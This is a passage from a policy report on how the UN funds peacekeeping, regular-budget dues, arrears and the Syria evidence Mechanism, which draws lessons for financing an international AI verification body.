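| J | Least developed countries | 90% | Bangladesh, Ethiopia |

The UN updates the levels every three years, and a country that climbs several levels at once has two or three years to adjust to its new rate. A country can also volunteer to pay more. Hungary agreed in 2000 to give up its discount gradually, but in 2009 it asked for a lower rate because peacekeeping had become more expensive and its economy was in trouble.

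States still bargain over parts of the scale. The Assembly never specified a criterion for Level C, and for 2025 to 2027 it gave the Bahamas, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia a special 7.5% discount, although all three belong to Level B. The permanent members pay for this discount, as they do for the others.

### How 22% becomes 26%

The United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024) lists every member's rate for 2025 to 2027, so readers can trace the American share from one scale to the other. The figures here are for 2026.

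The five permanent members together owe 51.947% of the regular budget, and the other 188 members owe the remaining 48.053%. After their discounts, those 188 owe 38.2845% of peacekeeping costs, which leaves a gap of 9.7685 percentage points.

The permanent members fill this gap of 9.7685 points in proportion to their regular shares. The United States accounts for 22 of their 51.947 points, or about 42%, so it covers that fraction of the gap, which is 4.137 points. This brings its peacekeeping share to 26.137%. All five permanent members pay the same surcharge of about 18.8% on their regular shares (9.7685 ÷ 51.947). The exact rate changes slightly from year to year as countries finish moving between levels, and the American share was 26.158% in 2025.

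| Member | Regular share | Peacekeeping share, 2026 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.00% | 26.14% | +4.14 |
| China | 20.00% | 23.77% | +3.76 |
| Britain | 3.99% | 4.74% | +0.75 |
| France | 3.86% | 4.58% | +0.73 |
| Russia | 2.09% | 2.49% | +0.39 |
| Japan | 6.93% | 6.93% | 0 |
| Brazil | 1.41% | 0.28% | −1.13 |
| India | 1.11% | 0.22% | −0.88 |
| Bangladesh | 0.010% | 0.001% | −0.009 |

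Very little of the surcharge pays for discounts to the poorest countries, whose regular shares are so small that the 90% discount in Level J costs the permanent members less than 0.2 points. Level I, which includes several large middle-income economies, accounts for 7.5 of the 9.8 points. The discounts for Brazil, Mexico and India come to 2.9 points.

The peacekeeping budget for 2026–27 is $5.1 billion, according to Human Rights Watch. The surcharge adds about $210 million to the American bill. A member that pays the minimum regular-budget rate and gets the 90% discount owes about $5,100.

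States' rates can change considerably when their economies do. China's peacekeeping share rose from 18.7% in 2024 to 23.8% in 2025, while Britain's and France's fell. Russia dissociated itself from the new peacekeeping scale after accusing the UN of double standards in its statistics, but it did not ask for a vote, and its objection did not change what it owed.

### The American 25% cap

In the early 1990s the United States owed more than 30% of peacekeeping costs. Congress thought this was too much, and in 1994 it passed a law that limits American payments to 25% from the 1996 financial year onwards. The figure was a political choice and has no connection with the UN's formula.

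For many years the cap had little effect. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States was able to pay in full for long periods because Congress often raised the cap temporarily and the country also used credits, which are unspent funds from earlier missions that the UN returns to members. Congress has declined to raise the cap since the 2017 financial year, and the Trump administration stopped using credits to exceed it that year. President Biden resumed using credits in 2021, but by April 2024 the gap between the bill and the cap had still produced more than $1.1 billion in arrears since 2017, in addition to older debts.

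The United States still owes the unpaid part of its peacekeeping share, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. Some American policymakers want to pay the debt, while others do not accept that it exists.

At current rates, the cap leads the United States to withhold only about 1.1 of its 26.1 percentage points, or a little over 4% of its peacekeeping bill. If it paid everything else, the unpaid amount would take roughly 70 years to exceed the Article 19 limit. A fixed cap is a convenient way to withhold because the amount is small each year and the legislature does not have to object to any particular mission. The cap also applies to missions the American government wants.

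### Paying for a force the UN does not run

The new UN Support Office in Haiti is one of those missions. In a resolution on 30 September 2025, the Security Council authorised states to turn an existing multinational security mission into a "Gang Suppression Force" and asked the secretary-general to set up the office. Twelve members voted in favour and none against, while China, Russia and Pakistan abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes Transition of Multinational Security Support Mission in Haiti* (2025).

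The force and the office are legally separate. States send personnel to the force under the Council's authorisation, and the UN does not command them. The office is part of the UN. Its job is to give the force logistical and operational support, according to the UN Mine Action Service's page *United Nations Support Office in Haiti*. It also supports the UN's political mission in the country, and Haitian police and soldiers when they operate jointly with the force. The General Assembly approves the office's budget and charges members on the peacekeeping scale, so compulsory dues pay for a UN office whose main purpose is to support a non-UN force. The states in the force still have to find their own money or donors for whatever the office does not provide.

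The State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) estimated that the office would cost $300 million from October 2025 to June 2026. At 26.1%, the United States would owe $78.3 million, but the cap limited its payment to $75 million. This would leave $3.3 million unpaid, even though the United States had helped draft the resolution and the department told Congress that the force would help prevent Haiti's collapse and a wave of illegal immigration. At full strength the office should cost $400 million a year, which would leave about $4.5 million unpaid each year.

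The three countries that abstained also owe their shares. China's 23.8% comes to about $71 million, Russia's 2.5% to about $7.5 million and Pakistan's share to about $74,000. China and Russia could have avoided these charges only by vetoing the resolution.

The UN had used this arrangement before. Its support office in Somalia provides logistics for African Union troops. The UN's *Peacekeeping Assessments* for the last months of 2024 billed China alone $39 million for the office. That bill cites resolutions of the Security Council, which gave the office its mandate, and the General Assembly, which provided the money.

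The UN support offices for Haiti and Somalia suggest a possible way around the difficulty of charging all UN members for a separate AI treaty body. The UN could set up its own office to provide the treaty's inspectors with transport, secure communications or a laboratory. Those costs would be UN expenses, so even states outside the treaty would owe a share. However, the Haiti and Somalia offices do not prove that the General Assembly could set up such an office alone, because the Security Council authorised both. If an AI support office also needed the Council's approval, the United States and China would have to refrain from vetoing it.

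### What happened when Cyprus relied on donations

The Security Council had taken the opposite approach in Cyprus, where it created a peacekeeping force in March 1964 without requiring any member to pay. The dispute over the Congo bills was then near its height, and this avoided another argument. The countries that sent troops covered part of the cost, and the government of Cyprus and voluntary donors were supposed to cover the rest.

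Donations to the UN force in Cyprus never kept up with its spending. The UN fell years behind in reimbursing the countries that had sent troops, and by 1993 the force's account was about $200 million short. Those countries were in effect lending money to every member that had chosen not to donate. Canada, which had kept soldiers there since 1964, decided to withdraw them, and other governments reduced their contingents. The Security Council then had to choose between changing how it paid for the force and letting it shrink further.

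In May 1993 Russia cast its first veto since the end of the Soviet Union, blocking a proposal to switch to compulsory assessments for the UN peacekeeping force in Cyprus, citing the cost. Later that month the Security Council adopted a compromise under which voluntary contributions would continue and UN members would share any costs those contributions did not cover. Cyprus promised to pay a third of the cost, and Greece promised $6.5 million a year. The assessments began in June and applied only to new costs, so the UN had to keep appealing for donations to repay the old debt.

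The voluntary system kept a force in Cyprus for 29 years, much longer than the Suez or Congo operation lasted. It survived because a few governments were willing to wait for their money. A verification body would find that harder to repeat, because inspectors and technicians on its own payroll could not wait ten years for their salaries.

Compulsory dues have not secured the Cyprus force's income either. The State Department put the American share at $9.5 million for the year to June 2026, but its November 2025 plan provided for only $5.1 million.

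### Should permanent members pay more?

The Assembly justifies the surcharge by citing the permanent members' "special responsibilities" for peace and security. The veto strengthens this argument, because each permanent member can stop the Council from creating a mission and so never has to pay for a Council mission it could not have prevented. Japan has no veto, although it pays more towards peacekeeping than Britain, France or Russia.

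The peacekeeping surcharge matches veto power rather poorly because the formula follows income. Russia has the same veto as the United States, but its surcharge is 0.39 percentage points and the American one is 4.14. Russia pays less towards peacekeeping than Canada, which has no veto.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, objects that the formula moves costs from most members to a few states. *The U.S. Should Push for Fundamental Changes to the United Nations Scale* points out that more than three-quarters of members receive peacekeeping discounts, which the UN adds to the bills of the Security Council's permanent members. *The Window of Opportunity to Overhaul the U.N. Scale of Assessments* argues that even the smallest members should pay enough to have a reason to question budget increases. The foundation also wants minimum rates for all Council members, permanent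 or not, and wants large contributors to have more influence over budgets.

A minimum rate for permanent members would deal with the Russian anomaly. Higher minimums for the smallest states would raise very little money, but the point about incentives is fair, because a government that owes $5,100 has almost no financial reason to oppose a larger budget. Giving large payers more formal influence would be much harder, because the Charter gives each member one vote.

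The United States has a stronger case against the discounts for large middle-income countries, which make up most of the surcharge, than for its general claim that it is overcharged. The 22% ceiling on its share of the regular budget also lowers its peacekeeping bill, because the UN calculates the surcharge on the capped share.

The argument from the veto would be hard to apply to an AI verification body. The United States and China could not veto one that the General Assembly created over their opposition, but on the peacekeeping scale they would still owe 49.9% of its costs between them, compared with 42% on the regular scale. The Assembly could choose either scale. The UN General Assembly's *Programme budget for 2025* charged $25 million on the peacekeeping scale for the Peacebuilding Fund, which pays for projects in countries at risk of conflict and is not a peacekeeping mission. The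 American share was $6.5 million, and the State Department's November 2025 plan set aside nothing to pay it.

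## The UN's unpaid dues of 2025 and 2026

The Peacebuilding Fund was a small item on the American bill, but in 2025 the United States paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget. It also paid only about 30% of what the UN expected from it for peacekeeping, according to The Nation Thailand's *What happens if the UN goes bankrupt?* (2026). Earlier American governments had withheld money for particular items or kept to the 25% peacekeeping cap, but they usually paid most of the rest.

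UN members owed the regular budget $760 million at the end of 2024 (UN News, 2025). A year later they owed a record $1.57 billion, although more than 150 of the 193 members had paid in full. On 28 January 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told every member in a letter that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse" and could run out of cash by July.

The secretary-general did not name any debtors in his letter, but a UN official said that the United States owed nearly $2.2 billion to the regular budget, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026). The Express Tribune (2026) put the unpaid American dues at $827 million for 2025 and $767 million for 2026. The rest dated from the end of 2024, under President Biden.

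China pays in full but late. The UN asks for payment within 30 days of sending the bill, and in 2025 China paid its regular dues on 29 October. For 2026, UN data show a Chinese contribution of $641.4 million on 1 September, according to UNN's *The US paid off part of its debt to the UN*. China owed $429 million at the end of April, so the September figure probably includes earlier instalments. Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) blames the cash shortage mostly on the US and China. Money that arrives late in the year reduces a member's debt, but the UN may not have time to hire people or carry out the work it was meant to fund.

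### Budget cuts and partial payments

In December 2025 the General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, $270 million less than the year before, according to IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The total fell by about 7%, although official summaries often mention a 15% cut. The UN planned to abolish about 2,900 posts, nearly a fifth of its staff positions. It also cut peacekeeping spending by 15% and the number of civilian and uniformed personnel by a quarter.

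The shortage badly affected the UN's human rights investigators, whose work is closer to inspection than most of what the UN does. ISHR's *Governments approve major financial reform to alleviate UN cash crisis* reports that inquiries into atrocities in particular countries halved their monitoring capacity and that independent experts halved their country visits. A hiring freeze kept an inquiry into crimes in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo from becoming fully operational. Similar cuts at an AI verification body would leave data centres unmonitored, and a state planning to cheat could wait for them.

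Cutting the budget does little to close the gap left by a member that pays nothing, because it also lowers the other members' dues. The $270 million reduction lowered the American bill by about $59 million and the other members' bills by about $211 million. If the United States continued to pay nothing, the UN would need $270 million less but also collect $211 million less, so its shortfall would shrink by only about $59 million.

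The cuts could still help if they persuaded the United States to start paying again. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told a congressional subcommittee in April 2026 that the cuts had resulted from American withholding. In his written testimony, *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations* (2026), he argued that the government should now reward reforms with payments. Yeo (2026), a witness at the same hearing, also described the cuts as wins for American taxpayers and credited the US mission to the UN. Guterres had started his own efficiency programme in March 2025, but during a cash shortage that American non-payment had helped cause, so it is hard to separate the programme's effects from those of the withholding.

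In April 2026 the American government reportedly told other members that it would pay a "significant" part of its debt if the UN changed its pension system, eliminated more senior posts and made other reforms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). It had paid $160 million towards the regular budget earlier in the year. In September it paid another $725 million, along with $102 million for peacekeeping.

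| Account | US debt, 30 April 2026 | US debt, 30 September 2026 | China's debt, 30 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | $2.04 billion | $1.31 billion | $0.43 billion |
| Peacekeeping | $2.25 billion | $2.95 billion | $0.87 billion |
| Together | $4.28 billion | $4.26 billion | $1.30 billion |

The total the United States owed barely changed because new peacekeeping bills nearly offset the $827 million it paid in September. The September figures come from the Congressional Research Service, and the others from the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026), a record of a May briefing to the General Assembly's budget committee. The United States also owed $44 million for international criminal tribunals in April.

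The payments did not end the crisis. On 13 October Guterres proposed a slightly smaller regular budget for 2027, and UN officials warned that efficiency savings alone would not solve the cash problem, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). A week later India told other members that unpaid dues were still "unacceptably high" and called the peacekeeping accounts "more worrisome", The New Indian Express reported in *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

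### How the UN runs out of cash

The UN does not take bank loans to cover unpaid dues, whereas a government that is short of money can usually borrow. The UN's 1961 bond issue was an exception that the General Assembly had to authorise. When dues arrive late, the UN draws on its reserves and then slows its spending.

By October 2025 the UN had borrowed everything in its working capital fund. Catherine Pollard, the UN's head of management, told the budget committee that she expected to draw on a second reserve that month (United Nations, 2025). That reserve held $238 million at the end of September (United Nations charts, 2025), or about three weeks of spending under that year's budget. Once that was spent, the UN would have only the surplus cash of closed tribunals.

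The UN also slows spending by delaying purchases and freezing recruitment. In May 2026 Pollard said these measures would continue until the UN was sure it would have enough cash to meet its legal obligations through December. At that point it had enough only until mid-August, even though 106 members had already paid their regular dues for the year in full.

Each UN peacekeeping mission has a separate account, but the Assembly allows the UN to pool cash across active missions, so a well-funded mission may have to lend money to one whose members are behind on their dues. An AI verification body with its own account could likewise have to lend money to other parts of the UN unless the Assembly prohibited this.

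### The rule that returned money the UN had never received

For 75 years, the UN's financial rules made the shortage worse. If the UN spent less than its approved budget, it had to return the difference to members as credits against future bills. This is reasonable when members have paid and the UN has money left over, but the rule also applied when the UN had underspent because members had not paid.

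Suppose the UN has a budget of $1,000 million every year, and one member owes 22% but never pays. In the first year, the UN collects $780 million from the others and spends it all. Under the old rule, the missing $220 million counts as unspent and becomes a credit for all members, including the one that paid nothing. The paying members' share of the credit is 78%, or $171.6 million, so their next bill falls from $780 million to $608.4 million. The UN can then spend only $608.4 million, which creates a larger credit and reduces the following year's income to $474.6 million.

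The UN's income would fall by 22% each round, to $1,000 million × 0.78ⁿ after n rounds, even if every other member paid its bill on time. The actual decline was slower because credits took time to reach members. For example, credits from the peacekeeping year that ended in June 2025 affected the bills sent in July 2026. Late payments of old debts and other factors also changed the total.

The Assembly failed to agree on a solution when it adopted the budget in December 2025. By June 2026 the UN faced the prospect of returning $1.5 billion within a year. On 30 June the budget committee agreed by consensus to change the rule for a four-year trial, according to the UN's *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis* (2026).

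*How the Revised UN Credit-Return Methodology Works* (Camelli, 2026) explains that the UN now returns unspent money for a year only if it received that money for that year. It also returns money it had set aside for commitments it later cancelled, and any income above what it had budgeted. If a member has arrears, the UN subtracts the credit from that debt instead of from the member's next bill. The part of a credit that results from non-payment stays in a "memorandum account" until the member pays the missing dues.

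In the example, the UN received $780 million and spent all of it, so under the new rule it returns nothing. The other members owe $780 million again the next year. The UN still lacks 22% of its budget, but the gap no longer grows.

The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, expected the change to reduce the amount due back over the next 12 months to about $320 million. Without the change, "peacekeeping would have nearly collapsed", he said in PassBlue's *We’ve Prevented a Crash, Says UN Controller About the Organization’s Cash Woes* (2026). The Assembly will decide during its session beginning in September 2028 whether to keep the new rule.

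The founders of an AI verification body could adopt the new rule from the start at no cost to members that pay. They could also copy another part of the reform. The UN General Assembly's *Credit-return methodology* (2026) tells the secretary-general to identify separately the members that could not pay because of "external financial constraints". Russia's delegate said sanctions can cause such constraints by obstructing bank transfers. A state under sanctions may join an AI agreement, so the body would need a way to tell a blocked payment from a refusal to pay.

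### How the United States can owe billions and keep its vote

To apply Article 19's two-year limit, the UN compares a member's total debt with its total bill, including peacekeeping and the tribunals. The limit rises with the size of the member's bill, and the United States, which has the largest bill, has the highest limit.

For January 2027, the relevant years are 2025 and 2026. Schaefer put the American share of the 2025–26 peacekeeping budget at $1,408 million. The calculation below assumes that amount for both years and leaves out the small assessments for the tribunals.

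| | $ million |
|---|---|
| US regular dues for 2025 | 827 |
| US regular dues for 2026 | 767 |
| US peacekeeping dues for both years | 2,816 |
| **Approximate limit** | **4,410** |
| US debt on 30 September 2026 | 4,260 |
| US debt on that date if it had not paid in September | 5,087 |

The September payments put the United States about $150 million below the limit, when it would otherwise have been almost $700 million over. That margin is too small to be certain from these estimates, since the actual peacekeeping bills vary with each mission. But UN spokesman Farhan Haq said after the payments that the United States was no longer at risk of losing its vote in 2027, according to UNN.

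In casquebleu's *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (2025), Eugene Chen forecast that American debt could exceed $5.3 billion in 2026 and that the United States might have to pay about $1 billion to keep its vote. He thought it was unlikely to pay that much every year and would lose its vote in 2027 or 2028. The 2027 forecast now looks wrong, but a loss in 2028 remains possible because the United States will begin 2027 close to its limit and then be billed roughly $2 billion more. It will have to pay about that much during the year to stay below the limit.

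This suggests that Article 19 has some effect on a state that stops paying almost all its dues. Such a state can accumulate two years of debt, but it must then pay the equivalent of a full annual bill every year to keep its vote. The September payments were roughly what the United States needed to keep its vote, although an American official had said that any payment would depend on UN reforms. The United States also came close to losing its vote in the late 1990s, before Congress agreed to the deal that lowered its share.

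However, a state can choose which accounts to pay. The UN bills separately for most peacekeeping missions, and casquebleu describes the American approach as "à la carte". A dollar paid for the Haiti support office reduces the arrears counted under Article 19 by as much as a dollar paid for the regular budget. The United States could therefore refuse to pay into an AI verification account and protect its vote by paying for missions it likes.

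Countries with smaller dues can lose their vote over much smaller debts. Venezuela had already lost its vote by January 2026, when it owed the regular budget $38 million. In April it also owed $94 million for peacekeeping. The United States owed about 30 times as much in September and kept its vote. A country on the lowest rates is billed about $40,000 a year for the regular and peacekeeping budgets combined, so it can lose its vote over a debt of roughly $80,000.

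The Assembly let Bolivia and São Tomé and Príncipe keep their votes in 2025 despite their arrears, but Schaefer thinks it would probably not excuse the United States. The Assembly backed down from enforcing the rule in 1964–65, so there is still some doubt about whether members would enforce it against a permanent member of the Security Council.

Even if the United States lost its General Assembly vote over unpaid dues, it would keep its seat, vote and veto on the Security Council. It could still block sanctions, a peacekeeping mission, a binding order to admit AI inspectors or the Council's choice of a candidate for secretary-general. In the Assembly it would lose one vote out of 193, and Schaefer estimates that other members have agreed with it in about 35% of recorded votes over the past 40 years.

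Article 19 would be hard to make stricter. Amending the Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council, so the United States could block a change aimed at it. The founders of a treaty body could more easily set stricter rules before anyone joined. They could suspend a member's vote after one year of unpaid dues instead of two, or apply the limit to each account separately. They could also suspend something more valuable than a vote, such as access to inspection reports, although that might give a hostile state a reason to leave.

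### Who votes and who pays

Part of the American case for withholding dues is that the UN's budget rules are unfair. Schaefer points out that the United States owes more than 184 other members combined across the regular and peacekeeping budgets, but has the same single vote as a country that owes less than $40,000.

His figures for groups of countries strengthen the argument. Without China, the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, accounts for only 11% of the regular budget and 4.3% of peacekeeping costs. Its members could approve a budget on their own if they voted together. The 18 large contributors in a group that coordinates on UN budgets owe 63% of the regular budget but are far short of the 65 votes needed to block a budget.

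In practice, the states that pay little have not used this power to impose ever larger budgets. The Assembly cut the regular budget for 2026 and the peacekeeping budget for 2026–27, and it adopted most of the peacekeeping texts in June by consensus. One exception was the budget for the UN force in Lebanon, which the budget committee approved by 139 votes to 4. Only Argentina, Costa Rica and Israel joined the United States in voting against, so no other large payer opposed it. The United States owes about $117 million of the $446 million budget at current rates, but its delegate objected to paragraphs asking Israel to pay $1.1 million for shelling a UN compound in 1996, not to the size of the budget.

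Members probably accepted the cuts partly because the United States had stopped paying. This means that a large payer can influence the budget despite having one vote, but also that it gets better results by breaking the rules than by voting. Schaefer himself warned that long delays and a complete lack of payment had weakened American influence.

Dues also do not measure everything a country contributes. Schaefer's table lists Nepal and Rwanda among the large contributors of peacekeeping troops, although their peacekeeping dues are only about $54,000 and $16,000 a year. The UN pays countries for the troops they send, but those countries' soldiers take the risks, and the payments are late when richer members do not pay their dues. In an AI agreement, a state with many data centres might similarly argue that accepting inspections is itself a contribution.

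Defenders of compulsory dues answer that every member accepted the duty to pay when it joined the UN, and ISHR's director cites Article 17. In the resolution of 30 June 2026, members also said that the cash crisis can end only if they pay "on time, in full and without conditions". The United States was then making its payments conditional, but it did not block the consensus.

The defenders have the better legal argument. Schaefer objects to how the Assembly divides costs and votes, but the United States helped write the Charter and ratified it with the voting rule already in it. It could have vetoed the admission of the countries that now outnumber it, because new members need the Security Council's recommendation. A state may want to renegotiate a rule that has become less favourable, but it still owes what it has already been billed.

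Consent given in 1945 is less convincing as evidence that the arrangement is fair today. The UN had 51 original members, and no American government since has had a realistic option of leaving rather than accepting every expense. Capacity to pay is a separate argument for the duty. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, said that one member owed most of the money "despite having the capacity to pay" (United Nations, 2026). This rebuts a claim of hardship, but it does not justify giving a country that provides 22% of the money about 0.5% of the votes.

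Consent would count for more in a new AI treaty, because governments would join knowing the current balance of power and could leave if they later objected. Those that left might still owe past dues. After the United States withdrew from the World Health Organization in January 2026, the agency's legal advisers said the country still owed its dues for 2024 and 2025.

The founders could also answer Schaefer's objection by requiring two majorities for every budget, one counted by members and the other by the share of costs they pay. If the United States and China joined and together owed 42% of the costs, the remaining members could pass a budget without them under a threshold of half the costs. Under a two-thirds threshold, the two countries could together block any budget, though neither could do so alone.

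## The Syria evidence mechanism: from donations to compulsory dues

Russia's dispute over the UN budget has been much narrower than the American one. Since 2019 Russia has tried to remove one office from the budget, the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, which collects evidence of serious crimes committed in Syria since March 2011 and passes it to prosecutors. The Mechanism cannot arrest or try anyone. The General Assembly created it without Syria's consent, funded it through donations for three years, and then charged every member state for it.

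### From donations to the regular budget

By the end of 2016, Russia had vetoed Security Council action on the Syrian war six times, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia's Bid to Block UN Financing for Syria Probe Defeated*. That December, the General Assembly set up the Mechanism by 105 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions.

The Mechanism depended at first on voluntary contributions, even to recruit professional staff and set up security systems. Human Rights Watch thought this put the work at risk because the team could not plan ahead. Building a war crimes case can easily take longer than a donor's commitment lasts.

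In December 2017 the Assembly asked the secretary-general to include the Mechanism in his proposed budget for 2020, so members accepted compulsory funding in principle two years before they had to approve an amount.

*Budget Battles at the UN* (Datt, 2025) describes how the UN turns such a proposal into a bill. The secretary-general first submits a budget. An advisory committee of 21 people, who are supposed to act as individuals and not for their governments, then recommends changes. These take effect unless the Assembly's budget committee decides otherwise. Another committee, made up of 34 states, reviews the work plan the money will fund. The budget committee, which includes every member state, then negotiates the final texts and sends them to the full Assembly.

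In December 2019, Russia and Syria proposed amendments in the budget committee to remove the Mechanism from the 2020 budget. China, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Myanmar supported them. The European Union, the United States, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Qatar and Turkey led the opposition, and members voted down every amendment. The Assembly approved $17.81 million for the Mechanism, and every member, including Russia and Syria, owed a share from January 2020.

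### The votes since 2019

Russia tried again in each of the next four years, proposing to delete every reference to the Mechanism from the UN's legal affairs programme. It argued that the Mechanism was illegal and did not need the money. Its delegate said that the Mechanism's own spending in 2020 proved the money was not needed, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 8th meeting* (2021). A year later he said that voluntary contributions were covering the Mechanism's costs, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Secretary-General's Proposed $3.12 Billion Programme Budget for 2022* (2021).

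The Mechanism's supporters had to win a second vote each time. In 2022, Syria's delegate pointed out that the 34-state planning committee had reached no consensus on the Mechanism, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the second part of the 25th meeting* (2023). The lack of consensus is probably why the yearly planning resolution did not include approval for the legal affairs programme. Qatar proposed adding the approval, and Russia opposed it. The same thing happened in 2023, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Proposed Programme Plan for 2024*.

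| December | For removing the Mechanism | Against | Abstaining | Share of votes cast against removal | Qatar's amendment, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 21 | 92 | 45 | 81% | 89 to 17 |
| 2021 | 22 | 88 | 45 | 80% | 92 to 16 |
| 2022 | 19 | 83 | 49 | 81% | 88 to 18 |
| 2023 | 19 | 76 | 39 | 80% | 82 to 14 |

The number of states voting to keep the Mechanism fell by 16 in three years, but Russia's side did not gain, because more members abstained or stayed away. Supporters still cast about four-fifths of the votes for or against, which would have met even the two-thirds rule for budget questions in the full Assembly. Yet fewer than half of the UN's 193 members voted for the Mechanism in any of these years. It survived because many states that did not want to support it openly abstained or stayed away instead of voting with Russia.

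The Assembly did the same with a new institution for finding people who went missing in Syria. In April 2024, Syria proposed giving it no money, and members rejected the proposal by 73 votes to 12, with 43 abstentions. The Assembly then approved the funds by 80 votes to 12, with 37 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Debates Legitimacy of International Mechanism for Investigating, Prosecuting Crimes* (2024).

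By December 2025 rebels had overthrown Bashar al-Assad's government, and Russia no longer asked for a vote on the Mechanism. The United Nations' meeting transcript, *Administrative and Budgetary Committee*, shows that the committee accepted Qatar's amendment without a vote. Russia called the Mechanism's founding resolution invalid and dissociated itself from the passages about the Mechanism, and Iran dissociated itself from the funding. A dissociation records a state's disagreement with part of a text but does not reduce what the state owes.

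At the same meeting, Russia moved on to a broader proposal with eight other states, to deny funding for 18 UN Human Rights Council resolutions, including two that extended an inquiry into violations in the war in Ukraine. The proposal failed by 85 votes to 14, with 48 abstentions.

A state that cannot win these votes may have more influence earlier in the process. Datt argues that China works quietly through the advisory committee, whose cuts to human rights spending stand by default, and then blocks consensus when other states try to reverse them. Her report, written for a human rights organisation, draws on interviews with 37 diplomats, officials and experts, but Russia declined to meet her and China did not reply. It deals mainly with the UN human rights office, not the Mechanism. If she is right, an AI verification body's budget could shrink even if its supporters win every public vote.

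Israel has also used the budget this way, as Russia and China have. Datt found that over the past twenty years Israel called most of the budget committee votes on denying money to Human Rights Council investigations, because it wanted to stop inquiries into the occupied Palestinian territory.

### Russia objected and paid

On 30 December 2020 Russia's delegate told the budget committee that his country did not recognise the Mechanism and would take this into account when planning its "financial obligations", which sounded like a threat to withhold money. Russia still paid its 2021 dues in full on 7 April, eight months earlier in the year than in 2020.

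The UN's lists of contributions show that Russia also paid its share of the regular budget in full for 2020, 2022 and 2026. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that a UN spokesman confirmed the same for 2025. The lists do not divide payments by activity, but each member's bill covers the whole regular budget, so a state that paid its bill in full paid its share of the Mechanism's costs.

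At its 2020 rate of about 2.4%, Russia owed roughly $428,000 for the Mechanism, out of regular dues of $67.5 million. If it had withheld only that amount every year, it would have taken about 300 years to reach the Article 19 limit, even without counting its peacekeeping dues, so fear of losing its vote can't explain why it paid.

One likely reason is that Russia wanted other things in the same budget. TASS's *Russia notes lack of consensus in UN on financing mechanism for investigations* (2021) quotes Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, as saying that the 2022 budget took account of Russian priorities such as settling conflicts. He complained about the Mechanism in the same briefing. The sum may also have been too small to be worth a dispute over arrears.

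China is a more useful example for AI because it is a much larger payer. It supported removing the Mechanism in 2019 and voted for removal in 2020 and 2022, yet it paid its regular dues in full for 2020 through 2022. At its 2020 rate of 12%, its share of the Mechanism was about $2.1 million.

Most of the other opponents paid too. Of the 21 states that voted to strike the Mechanism from the 2021 budget, 14 (67%) appear on the United Nations (2021) list of members that paid that year's dues in full, compared with 79% of all members. The seven states not on the list include Syria, Iran and Venezuela, which were under sanctions, so the lower rate does not prove that any of the seven withheld money because of the Mechanism.

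Russia has behaved differently towards the UN's international criminal tribunals, for which members receive a separate bill. According to UN figures, it owed them $28 million in 2025, more than a third of all unpaid tribunal dues, although its share of UN budgets is only between 2% and 2.5%. Sanctions could partly explain the debt, since Russia said in another UN debate that an American bank had declined one of its regular-budget transfers. But its regular dues did reach the UN in December 2025, so the tribunal debt looks more like a refusal than a banking problem.

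This comparison suggests that an AI verification body would be somewhat safer as one item in the regular budget than with a separate bill. The evidence is weak, though, because the sums for the Mechanism were tiny and the United States has often withheld money for particular items in the regular budget.

### What compulsory funding did for the Mechanism

Once the Mechanism joined the regular budget, every UN member was legally obliged to help fund it, but it was still short of money. In April 2024 its head, Catherine Marchi-Uhel, told the Assembly that the UN's cash shortage was preventing her from filling key posts, and that even the approved budget was too small to keep up with demand. The Mechanism still accepted donations, and Qatar had given $2.3 million since the Mechanism began.

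The opponents therefore did less financial damage than the general shortage of money. The United States had spoken in favour of the Mechanism in 2020 and voted to keep it, but its unpaid dues helped to leave the office short of staff. Russia paid dues that helped fund the office, even though it wanted to abolish it. A verification body funded from the UN budget could also run short because a government with no objection to verification withheld its dues for some other reason.

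Both sides thought the source of the money affected the Mechanism's standing. Qatar said that regular funding made it more credible and independent. Russia complained that the secretary-general had put it in the regular budget to give more legitimacy to a body Russia considered illegal, not because it needed funds. The source of the money probably did matter, because a body that depends on a few governments' donations is easier to dismiss as their instrument.

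### The case against the Mechanism, and the replies

Russia argued that the Assembly had broken the UN Charter, its own financial procedures and its planning rules by creating the Mechanism and putting it in the budget. Syria based the Charter argument on Article 12, which bars the Assembly from making a recommendation on a dispute or situation while the Security Council is exercising its functions on that matter, unless the Council asks for one. The Council was dealing with Syria and had not asked, so in Syria's view the Assembly had taken over the Council's role.

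The other main objection was that Syria had never consented. Its government had not requested technical assistance from the UN, and the UN had not consulted it. Syria's delegate said no one could expect his government to accept evidence collected in this way, and he doubted the Mechanism could prove who had handled each item. He also thought the governments supporting the Mechanism should pay for it.

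Switzerland and Liechtenstein replied that the Assembly had repeatedly confirmed, by wide margins, that it wanted to fund the Mechanism from the regular budget. The European Union said the budget committee's job was to fund what other UN bodies had decided, not to reopen their decisions. These are good reasons for the committee to approve the money, but they do not show that the original decision was lawful, because the Assembly could not gain the power to create the Mechanism by voting for it again.

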